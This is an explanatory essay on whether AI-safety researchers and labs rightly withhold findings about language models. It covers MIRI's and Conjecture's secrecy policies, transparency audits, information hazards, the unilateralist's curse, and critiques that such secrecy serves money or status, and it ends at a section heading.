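# Secrecy about language models in AI safety: deliberate obstruction or reasonable precaution?

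## What is being withheld, by whom, and what the accusation says

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict words in a very large body of text. This training gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, and developers then adapt it to answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks. AI safety is the field that studies how such systems could do serious harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Some people in the field keep some of their findings about language models private because they fear what others would do with them. Some also want the law to restrict the research.

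Critics call this obstruction and suspect that talk of danger hides a desire for power, profit or status. Defenders answer that slower diffusion (the spread of knowledge, methods or models beyond those who first have them) gives alignment research more time. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A third group thinks the fear is sincere but the secrecy is still harmful.

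### Why secrecy stands out in machine learning

Chip makers are expected to keep their production methods secret, but machine learning researchers grew used to sharing theirs. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes how this sharing works. Researchers write short papers for a handful of large conferences. Once a paper is out, anyone can use its ideas, though the authors can ask for a citation. Colleagues generally expect the code as well. Where retraining a model would take weeks and thousands of dollars, they also expect the trained model and any new dataset that went into it. Jobs and promotions depend on publications, so researchers have good reason to comply. There were always exceptions, such as the in-house datasets that Google and Facebook researchers used without sharing.

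All this is meant to let other scientists check a result and build on it. Shevlane stresses that AI is unusual because the best evidence for a result is often a working machine. A biologist can document a new beetle with photographs, but publishing a model so that others can verify its scores also gives everyone the model itself, for any use they like.

AI researchers' attachment to openness is old and fairly strong. According to the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), most of the editorial board of the field's flagship journal resigned in 2001 over subscription fees and closed access, and joined JMLR instead. Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018) notes that about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, promised in 2018 not to write, review or edit for a new subscription journal. Those disputes were only about who pays to read a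 paper, so people noticed when the AI company OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in 2019, citing misuse. A press story of the time, quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), contrasted the decision with "most significant research milestones in AI".

The norm has since weakened, at least among the companies with the strongest models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, when OpenAI and much of the industry began keeping their models closed and their training procedures secret. Meta partly reversed this in February 2023 with its Llama model, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that keep secrets today are therefore behaving much like their competitors, but secrecy is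 still a departure from the norm for a nonprofit research group.

### What there is to withhold

"Knowledge about language models" covers different things, and we can infer little about the rest from a decision to share one of them. In their review of how other fields handle dangerous findings, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that a developer also chooses the audience (the public, screened applicants, a few trusted researchers) and the timing. The table shows what three kinds of recipient stand to gain.

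| Kind of knowledge | A rival developer gains | A misuser gains | An outside safety researcher gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and algorithms | A direction that works, without paying for the failures | Little at once, since few misusers can train a large model | Early warning of what future systems will be like |
| Implementation details: architecture, training procedure, settings | The means to reproduce the model, given enough computing power | Little, unless the misuser is a state or has similar funds | Clues to why the model behaves as it does |
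| Code | Months of engineering | Tools for adapting a model to a new purpose | The ability to rerun an experiment and find mistakes |
| Training data | Material that is slow and costly to collect | Any private or dangerous text it contains | A check on whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Weights | The finished model, free | A copy that no company can monitor or switch off | A view of the model's internal workings |
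| Ways of getting more out of a finished model: prompts, tools, further training | Better performance from models it already owns | Abilities that the developer missed or tried to block | A truer estimate of the worst the model can do |
| Test results | A sign of what is possible and worth chasing | A pointer to the most useful model for a harmful task | Evidence of how large the risk is |
| Safety findings | Methods for making a product more reliable | A list of weaknesses to exploit | Methods to build on and failures to look for |

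The practical difficulty is that none of the items in the table would help only safety researchers. A document that lets an outsider find a flaw may also help with capabilities research, which is work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less computation. As Wasil and colleagues observe, publication also cannot be undone, whereas a developer who withholds something can still publish it later.

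Developers can release a model's weights while disclosing little about how they made it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 downloadable models, or groups of models, against 24 requirements about data, computing power and methods. The 27 entries that came with weights and little else met 5.19 requirements on average, while the 14 that also came with substantial code and data resources met 16.07. Some of that gap is built in, since access to code and data helped decide which group a model belonged to. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that the published description of the training data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model, amounts to "trillions of tokens" and a few subject areas. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 to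 39% in 2025.

None of the 41 entries met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

### Who does the withholding

The people accused work in several kinds of organisation. Some belong to small independent groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the London start-up Conjecture, which both adopted rules that keep results internal unless someone decides to release them. Philanthropic funders support such groups, and the best known is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025). Secrecy matters to funders because a field that hides its work has trouble attracting money and talent. Nonlinear, an incubator that studied the subject before launching any projects, mentions this problem in its reading notes.

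OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build frontier language models, and all have had leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic. Wasil and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 statement that it rarely publishes capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. They also cite an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

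Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group averaging 36. The group below them averaged 15 and included Mistral and the image company Midjourney, neither of which was founded out of fear of AI. Since 2024 Mistral had lost 37 points and Meta 29, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 5 for Anthropic. The team changed many of its questions between the two editions, and companies that prepared their own reports did better, so the exact drops may not be reliable. Still, if safety worries were the main cause of secrecy in the industry, one would expect the companies with those worries to score lower than the others.

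Outside evaluators see information that the public does not, and they agree to keep some of it confidential. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although the companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic showed the evaluators but not the public, including results of internal monitoring and five passages cut from the published version of a risk report. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially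 sensitive.

The arrangement can work well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that nothing redacted was important to the evaluators' conclusions, apart from exceptions they flagged. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the evaluators spent about 11 weeks with internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

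Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that an evaluator's verdict on a company's claims is not enough without the evidence behind it. In Cotra's view, the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for certifying such claims, and other researchers cannot develop those methods if they never see the evidence.

### Information hazards and exfohazards

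People who withhold findings on safety grounds usually use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard". Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People also commonly use the term, often shortened to "infohazard", for the information itself. Under Bostrom's definition, the harm need only be possible. He expressly left aside how likely or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing, so calling something an information hazard is not by itself a reason to hide it.

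Bostrom classified information hazards by what causes the harm. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough to make others try it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Model weights are clearly data in this scheme. A new training method may be mostly an idea, in which case a company that announces the result but hides its code has still given most of it away. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to backfire, because an adversary who notices them learns that the information is valuable.

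The category of information hazards is wide enough to include the risk that a competitor learns a firm's methods, and even the risk to a criminal that the police learn where he is. A company can therefore correctly call a trade secret an information hazard when disclosure would harm only the company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in the 2022 post *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* that "infohazard" should refer only to things a person would rather not hear, like the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that is harmless or even useful to the average person who learns it but damages society if many people know it. His realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. One reader objected that people in biodefence already used Bostrom's broader sense of "infohazard" and should be allowed to keep it.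 The new word is still ambiguous, though, since the essay *Can knowledge hurt you?* gives military plans and corporate trade secrets as examples of the same category.

### Three claims inside one accusation

The accusation is that people in AI safety maliciously obstruct the spread of knowledge about language models. It combines claims about conduct (they withhold knowledge), aim (they do so to slow its spread) and motive (they want control or something for themselves, and conceal it). People tend to argue about all three at once and count evidence for one as evidence for the others.

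Developers' conduct is the easy part of the accusation to check. Anyone can compare what a developer has published with a checklist, as the transparency audits do, and a great deal is missing.

Showing that a company withholds information to slow others down requires evidence of its purpose, such as a rule or a statement. A company may instead leave out its data sources because it fears a copyright suit or because nobody had time to write the documentation. Anthropic did state its purpose to METR, saying that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That settles the question of aim in this case, at least.

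Deliberately keeping knowledge from spreading does not prove a bad motive. If a biologist worked out how to make smallpox more contagious and locked the result away so that no one else would learn it, hardly anyone would call her malicious. It is fair to ask whether language models are dangerous enough for the comparison to hold, but someone who misjudges the danger can still be honest.

Malice in the sense meant here requires concealment, so self-interest alone does not qualify. When OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Anthropic likewise cited commercial sensitivity alongside misuse. A critic can reply that admitting to a little self-interest is a good way to hide a lot of it. That may be true, but the critic then has to show that there is more self-interest than the company admitted.

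A wish for control is harder to identify, because part of the publicly stated case for secrecy already involves control. Wasil and colleagues argue that careful publication policies could widen the gap between the leading developers and the rest, which they consider desirable only if the leaders are fairly responsible. Both sides can therefore agree that withholding may concentrate power, but they disagree about whether that is its purpose and whether the people who gain power deserve trust.

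Anthropic's redactions alone don't show whether the company was acting from caution or commercial interest. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and a company that meant this would not want to give its rivals a method for going faster. By November, Chan and Huamani report, Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest share offering in history, which would give it a reason to protect its lead. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to find cases where they would lead to different decisions, such as a safety finding that is useless to competitors but embarrassing to the company, or a dangerous result that would help the company commercially if published.

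## The case for keeping technical knowledge private

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", and that it would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI is a nonprofit with no AI product to sell, so commercial advantage is unlikely to explain its secrecy. Nate Soares, who signed the announcement, presented it as an account of his beliefs and did not expect it to persuade every reasonable person.

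### MIRI's five reasons

MIRI's research at the time was mostly what it calls "deconfusion", which means improving people's concepts until they can think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but students today can avoid that confusion because Georg Cantor and others developed better concepts. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" or "aiming" an AI at a task. It thought developers would need to understand these ideas clearly before they could safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

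MIRI gave five reasons for closing its research:

1. It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.
2. Half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, and most scientists could ignore them until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.
3. Researchers make faster progress when they are not writing up their work or defending their intuitions to a wide audience.
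4. Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and people think more freely when they don't have to worry about that.
5. Some of these fears turn out to be silly, but somebody still has to check them. Under the new rule, researchers could share an idea with colleagues straight away and do the checking only before a wider release.

Only the last two reasons mention dangerous knowledge, and even those are partly about worry slowing researchers down. The second and third would also apply to mathematicians working on something harmless. The policy is therefore weaker evidence of a belief that the research could produce dangerous findings than people tend to assume.

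To explain the danger, MIRI compared two pieces of mathematics, one of which was interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, which introduces small errors. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and each operation returns new bounds. For example, the square root of a number between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. This doesn't speed up calculations. Its only use is to guarantee that the error is no larger than the user assumed, so its discoverer could publish it without any risk of accelerating AI.

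The people who invented machine learning relied on probability theory, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. This is true even though the theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so while hardly thinking about probability.

If MIRI's results resembled interval arithmetic, it would want AI developers everywhere to read them. But they might instead resemble probability theory, in which case the concepts that made AI easier to align might also make it easier to build. MIRI did not know which they would resemble, and it could take years to find out. It concluded that it should be slow to release anything, with "potentially very long delays".

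Soares thought this danger was smaller if AGI was close, because an abstract idea would not have time to influence how developers built AGI. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. By this reasoning, someone who now expects AGI within a few years has less reason to hide abstract theory, but still has plenty of reason to hide a method for training current models faster.

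The claim that people think better in private comes from MIRI's own experience. Its researchers, including Soares, noticed that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. MIRI then tried retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. MIRI relied on these self-reports and did not compare what open and closed sessions produced. It also suggested that part of the effect arises because people spend a lot of attention on how their work will look to others. If this explains most of the effect, researchers could get the same benefit from a few months of privacy, with no rule against publishing afterwards.

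MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved money. Outsiders could not build on its insights as they appeared and would offer less criticism. Secrecy would also create social problems and extra administrative work. MIRI hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and it was not very worried about slowing down outsiders because few of them seemed to be getting much from its papers. It expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full and still move faster overall. Others who accept that MIRI was sincere, such as the researcher Beren Millidge, think this kind of secrecy harms safety research.

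It is unclear how much MIRI hid for fear of speeding up AI. In 2025 a critic wrote that it had withheld most of its work for this reason, and a member of MIRI's staff replied that the point was "a little overrepresented". The employee said the fear explained MIRI's closed-by-default rule, but not why it publishes no complete list of its outputs and spending. MIRI looks for donors who will fund unusual projects without a detailed justification of each one. The employee also called a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said it led to essentially nothing. If so, outsiders missed little, and the episode cannot show whether hiding a real discovery would have helped.

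### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture has commercial investors, so there is more reason to suspect it of ordinary business secrecy. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out in detail who may tell what to whom. The company published the policy partly to encourage accountability, adding "shame on us if we break this principle."

The policy covers only information that would speed up the development of AGI. Conjecture specified that it was about "infohazards, not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc.", so an employee has no grounds under it for burying an embarrassing result. The company gave five examples of what to protect:

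- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique for training them faster
- a theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a technique that is already in the literature
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are what Bostrom would call attention hazards. The policy excludes reputational concerns, which rules out one selfish use of it, but all five would also make sensible trade secrets, so commercial advantage remains a possible motive.

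Every project gets one of three labels:

- **Secret:** only people named on a written list may know about it. The list can include outsiders. Everything related to the project is secret unless the group has agreed in writing that a particular detail can go further.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, for example Conjecture and one other safety organisation. Nobody may put the information in a paper or on a public forum.
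- **Public:** anyone may know, though staff should still use some discretion.

When a project begins, its leader and the company's "infohazard coordinator" discuss what it covers, what is already written down, who knows about it and who ought to. They then choose a label and, if the project is secret or private, list who can have access. The coordinator is the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who has access to every secret. Any employee can ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. A new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret.

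To let someone else in on a secret, a member talks to the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. Leahy settles disputes and can veto even a unanimous choice. A secret project becomes private only if all its members and Leahy agree. A private project becomes public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outside researchers agree. Conjecture was still recruiting those researchers in July 2022. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior managers. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession decides.

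Conjecture defended its short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74%. With a 95% chance each, it falls to 21%, and with 90%, to 4%. This assumes that one person's leak doesn't affect the chance of another's, which may not be true in a small company, but a leak still becomes more likely as more people know the secrets.

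Conjecture's employees, if asked directly, must admit that they are following a policy that hides some things, and explain why. This openness about concealing its findings bears on the accusation of malice. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules so that they could all talk more freely in confidence. It later said that many had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to one like it.

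### How far to go

Leahy had earlier led EleutherAI, a volunteer group known for building language models and giving them away, and some people saw Conjecture's policy as a reversal. Leahy denied this. He said EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything and had delayed or withheld a number of its discoveries "for precisely such infohazard reasons". He was defending his own consistency, and he did not say what the discoveries were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they mattered. Still, he described a fairly modest aim, which was for people to decide deliberately each time whether to publish.

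In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) made a more specific proposal about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and thought that making its research private would stunt its growth. But he expected that researchers who understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety would stumble on serious capability improvements first, so he proposed that they start working in private before that happened. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should worry about openly published capabilities research long before interpretability.

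Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, recommended different degrees of publicity for different findings. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper online or submit it to a large conference. Each option reaches more people than the last, and a larger share of them will be mainly interested in capabilities. A researcher might share a basic insight into how networks compute only with trusted people, but can safely submit one more example of a known mechanism to a large conference. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that publishing minor results without harm teaches a researcher little about what a major one would do, because most findings hardly matter and a few matter enormously.

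Others want almost complete silence. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that practically all ideas about AI are potentially exfohazards (information that is dangerous to make public). Leake believes that building an aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is much harder than building any superintelligence, and that far more people and money are going into the easier task. Published ideas will therefore tend to help the easier task more. On this view, a finding is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, which Leake thinks almost never happens.

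Leake rejected most excuses for sharing ideas publicly, arguing that drawing more attention to an idea can do harm even if it is already public, and that even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. Leake thought researchers should share ideas only in private with people they trust, but admitted that no infrastructure for this existed and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves until it did.

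Even people who favour secrecy find it hard to agree on what to keep secret. When readers asked for exceptions, Leake listed topics that have more to do with what goals an AI should have than with how to instil them, including decision theory and embedded agency. But MIRI had once worried enough about its own decision theory to check whether it was dangerous before releasing it, and another reader objected that embedded agency could be harmful too.

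### Weighing safety progress against lost time

A simple model clarifies the disagreement. Suppose alignment researchers need another W months to finish their work, and dangerous AI will arrive in T months. Their margin is T − W months, and if it is negative, the AI arrives first. Publishing a finding saves them S months of work but brings dangerous AI forward by A months. The new margin is (T − A) − (W − S), a change of S − A. On this model, people should publish if S is greater than A.

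Rediscovery limits what secrecy can achieve. If a rival developer would find an idea in R months anyway, withholding it can delay dangerous AI by at most R months, because the rival could then do whatever it would have done with the idea today. The safety benefit of publishing now depends on whether the rival would publish. If it would, alignment researchers would get the finding a little later anyway, so publishing early gains less. If the rival would keep the idea secret, alignment researchers would never get it, so the original discoverer has a stronger reason to publish now.

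The numbers in this example are invented. A safety group has found a new way to read a model's internal states. Publishing it would save alignment researchers three months of work. Developers might also be able to turn it into a better training method, which would make dangerous AI arrive ten months sooner. The last column compares each choice with telling nobody.

| Situation | Safety work saved | Expected time lost | Change in the margin |
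|---|---|---|---|
| The group publishes; 20% chance that developers can use the finding | 3 months | 20% of 10 = 2 months | +1 month |
| The group publishes; 40% chance that developers can use it | 3 months | 40% of 10 = 4 months | −1 month |
| The same 40% chance, but a company would find it within 5 months and keep it secret | 3 months | at most 40% of 5 = 2 months | at least +1 month |
| The same 40% chance and no rediscovery, but the group tells only trusted researchers, with a 10% chance of a leak | 2 months | 10% of 4 = 0.4 months | +1.6 months |

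Whether the group should publish depends on whether the chance in the first two rows is 20% or 40%, which nobody can measure. Private sharing comes out best, which helps to explain why Soares favours a network of researchers at different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. It also shows why Conjecture cares so much about leaks. If ten trusted people each have a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the risk of a leak is close to 10%.

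MIRI would dispute the model's assumption that every month of safety work is equal. It expects alignment to be partly a serial problem, in which some ideas cannot come until earlier ones have matured. If so, a thousand new researchers could do a lot of work in parallel without shortening the wait very much. Publishing would then save less time than it seemed to, but would accelerate AI just as much.

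A reader of Soares's post reached the opposite conclusion by comparing two worlds five years on. In one, AI is six months further ahead, but everyone who builds models has and uses good free tools for looking inside them. In the other, AI is six months behind and the tools do not exist. The reader preferred the first, because software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. In the model's terms, A is six months, and the reader thinks S would be larger.

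The argument for secrecy depends most on the assumption that safety findings can speed up AI significantly. One researcher who replied to Leake tested this by comparing the sizes of the two fields, assuming that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety and that both groups are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by about 10%. If they instead stopped publishing, and this made them half as productive, safety research would slow down by 50%. Unless safety researchers are unusually good at advancing capabilities by accident, secrecy would slow safety research far more than it slowed capabilities.

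Someone replied that safety research had already advanced capabilities by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of safety research and allowed OpenAI to turn a strange text predictor into a very useful product. The researcher they were answering was sceptical of this example. Hobbhahn and Chan had found a smaller one. Anthropic's interpretability work on "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its text, was a core motivation for two papers on more capable models, as the papers' authors confirmed. Apart from those two cases, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities. They were not entirely reassured, because better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both safety and capabilities.

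There is some evidence that safety findings help capabilities research, but as of 2023 the known effects of interpretability on capabilities were small. A defender of secrecy can reply that one large exception would be enough to matter. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a finding that looks exceptional, but it gives much less support to Leake's rule, which covers nearly everything.

Secrecy also helps only if alignment researchers use the extra time it gives them. If they stop making progress because they cannot read each other's work, the time they need (W) grows along with the time they have (T), and the margin may not improve.

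### The unilateralist's curse

The model so far covers only decisions made by one person or group. Often several people know the same thing, and any of them could publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well.

In this model, each of N people wants what is best for everyone and will act alone if the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. Their estimates vary randomly around the truth. If publication would do more harm than good, and each person has a probability p of misjudging this, the probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten people and a 10% chance of error each, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that somebody publishes. Conjecture made the same calculation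 for leaks, but in this model nobody is careless or disloyal, and the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether publication happens.

Sensible people can still release harmful knowledge by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues considered a case in which the true harm is as large as the typical error people make in estimating it. With four people, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistaken release is about one in two.

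One of their historical examples also shows how hard it is to judge the risk of rediscovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made an enormously powerful explosion possible. He decided to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

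Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group is no longer biased towards action. Discussing a dangerous finding can help, but it also begins to spread the finding. People can also adjust their own judgement without talking to anyone. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever they estimate that the value of acting is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and if four could, above the full size of a typical error.

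The group could also let one member decide. The three philosophers point out that even choosing the tallest person would work, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. They think people are more likely to accept a majority vote or a law. MIRI has since moved toward a legal approach by drafting an international treaty that would restrict some AI research.

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Ruthenis (2023) asked fellow alignment researchers not to pass on anything that a colleague had told them and considered dangerous, even if they found the worry ridiculous. They could share the idea if they already knew it or later found it themselves. One reader wanted to add a time limit, so that someone who would have had the idea a week later anyway would have to keep quiet for only a week.

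Conjecture's policy requires every member of a project to agree before anything becomes public, so the most worried member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block something. Suppose a finding would do a lot of good, and each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. There is then a 65% chance that the finding stays private. Such a rule makes sense only if wrongly releasing a finding is much worse than wrongly withholding it. People who expect AI to cause human extinction tend to believe this, but the unilateralist's curse doesn't show that it's true.

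The 65% figure also assumes that people make mistakes independently. Ten researchers who read the same forums and trust the same experts may well be right or wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%, however many researchers there were.

The historical evidence for holding back is mixed. Warnings against "unilateral" action can be used to discourage almost anything, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. It concludes that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific harm.

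Bostrom and colleagues had raised the same doubt themselves. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that pressure to conform used to be so strong that a bias towards acting alone may have usefully offset it. Modern science rewards people for being first, so they suspect the pressure is now much weaker.

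Another assumption of the model is that everyone who could publish has the common good in mind. This is a reasonable assumption about a small circle of alignment researchers, but a company may publish a method to attract staff or customers. If a company finds and publishes an idea that the researchers withheld, their restraint will only have delayed its spread.

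## The accusation that secrecy serves power, money or status

Critics of AI safety doubt that people who withhold findings do so for the common good. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made one of the more careful versions of this argument in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor argued that people in the field face pressure to predict that AGI will arrive soon, whether or not the evidence supports it, and that secrecy can shield such predictions from criticism.

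### Secret reasons for a public alarm

Suppose an organisation announces that AGI is near. Its staff won't explain why, because they say their reasons include ideas about how to build AGI, and spreading those ideas would bring it nearer. An honest group with real knowledge might say this, but so could a group with none, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. If the outsider objects that current methods look too weak, the staff can reply that anyone who knew what they know would disagree. Waiting is a weak test too, because a ten-year forecast can't be proved wrong until the ten years are up, and by then the organisation will have spent its donors' money.

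The announcement helps the organisation in several ways. A donor who expects a catastrophe within ten years has a reason to give now to whoever seems to know most about it. People who hold a secret gain status, because others have to defer to them and critics without access look uninformed. Outsiders also can't distinguish an organisation that has discovered nothing from one whose discoveries are too dangerous to show.

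A donor learns little when an organisation announces that it has secret reasons to expect AGI soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one organisation in five has good secret reasons, and that all of those say so. If all the others would say so too, because it brings in money and respect, the chance that a given announcement rests on good reasons is still one in five. If half of the others would, the chance rises to one in three. If saying so required a sacrifice that only one in twenty of the others would make, the chance would be about 83%. Claiming to have a secret requires almost no sacrifice, so a donor should listen more to people who have given something up, though they may still be sincerely wrong.

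MIRI fits this pattern only partly. It said it was in a hurry, but its argument for secrecy did not depend on a short timeline, since Soares thought hiding abstract theory mattered less if AGI was close. Taylor's criticism applies most strongly where the hidden reasons are supposed to support the forecast.

### Replies to Taylor

Much of the argument in the essay's comments was about the word "scam". One reader thought Taylor had shown at most that people were honestly reporting conclusions shaped by unconscious bias. He wrote that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then retreated to saying that she probably had some bias like everyone else. Taylor answered that she did not know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying to people, but did know that he ran a pyramid scheme. Another reader added that Charles Ponzi had a plausible trading idea at first, and may have taken on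 more than he could handle before he found out that transaction costs ruined it.

Taylor's answer is reasonable as a point about institutions, which can mislead donors even if everyone in them is sincere. It also means her argument does not establish malice, even if it is entirely right.

The first reader also said that someone could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, and another reader roughly sketched one. This reader argued that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers at the time. The reader added that many researchers, especially those who had lived through earlier collapses, feared that the field would lose credibility and funding when the hype collapsed, and that a distant date looked properly scientific. Taylor accepted that such pressures existed and said that people could take them into account along with the others.

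Neither commercial nor academic researchers look neutral here. One reply pointed out that think tanks and universities sell advice, so they advertise themselves well by warning that a technology brings great opportunities and great risks and that people need guidance. Even a nonprofit with nothing to sell has a selfish reason to sound alarmed, because it needs attention, grants and recruits.

The most direct defence of secrecy was a comparison with nuclear weapons. When physicists first wondered whether an atomic bomb was possible, discussing the question openly would have had drawbacks, and one reader thought it was sensible to keep quiet. The same could be true of AI. If someone expects AGI soon because technology X and technology Y seem to fit together, saying so publicly makes it more likely that somebody will combine them.

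Another reader imagined a researcher, Alice, who thinks a topic is dangerous for reasons that only make sense to someone who understands it. She can't share the information or explain why she can't, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust her. In a related example, a critic writes that biological weapons are too hard to make to be worth worrying about. Alice would rather let the public believe something false than reply with a list of steps that would kill thousands of people. Critics can therefore have an advantage in open debate, because the people with the best rebuttals keep quiet.

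These examples show that Taylor's pattern can be innocent, but they don't help an outsider recognise when it is. One proposal in the discussion would help a little. A forecaster could publish a full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive and say how much of the reasoning rests on undisclosed technical views. They would disclose the rest of the reasoning, which draws on ordinary considerations such as how often similar forecasts came true. Donors could then see how much they were taking on trust, and anyone could score the forecast later.

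A respected group that announces a short timeline but withholds its reasons could still leak information by prompting rivals to search for them. A reader recalled that the American justification for the Space Shuttle did not make sense, so Soviet officials inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready. The reader thought that if there had been a secret use, the officials might well have worked it out from knowing that the Americans had one. Withholding the reasons still leaks much less than publishing them, and an organisation that has already announced a short timeline has already caused most of that leak.

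Six years later, one participant in the discussion said they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The enthusiasts of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people drastically underrated AI, even though some of their arguments were bad. This counts against anyone who used Taylor's essay to dismiss short timelines. But it does not show that anybody's secret reasons were good, since a forecaster can be right by luck or for reasons that were already public.

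### Fear as a way to regulate competitors away

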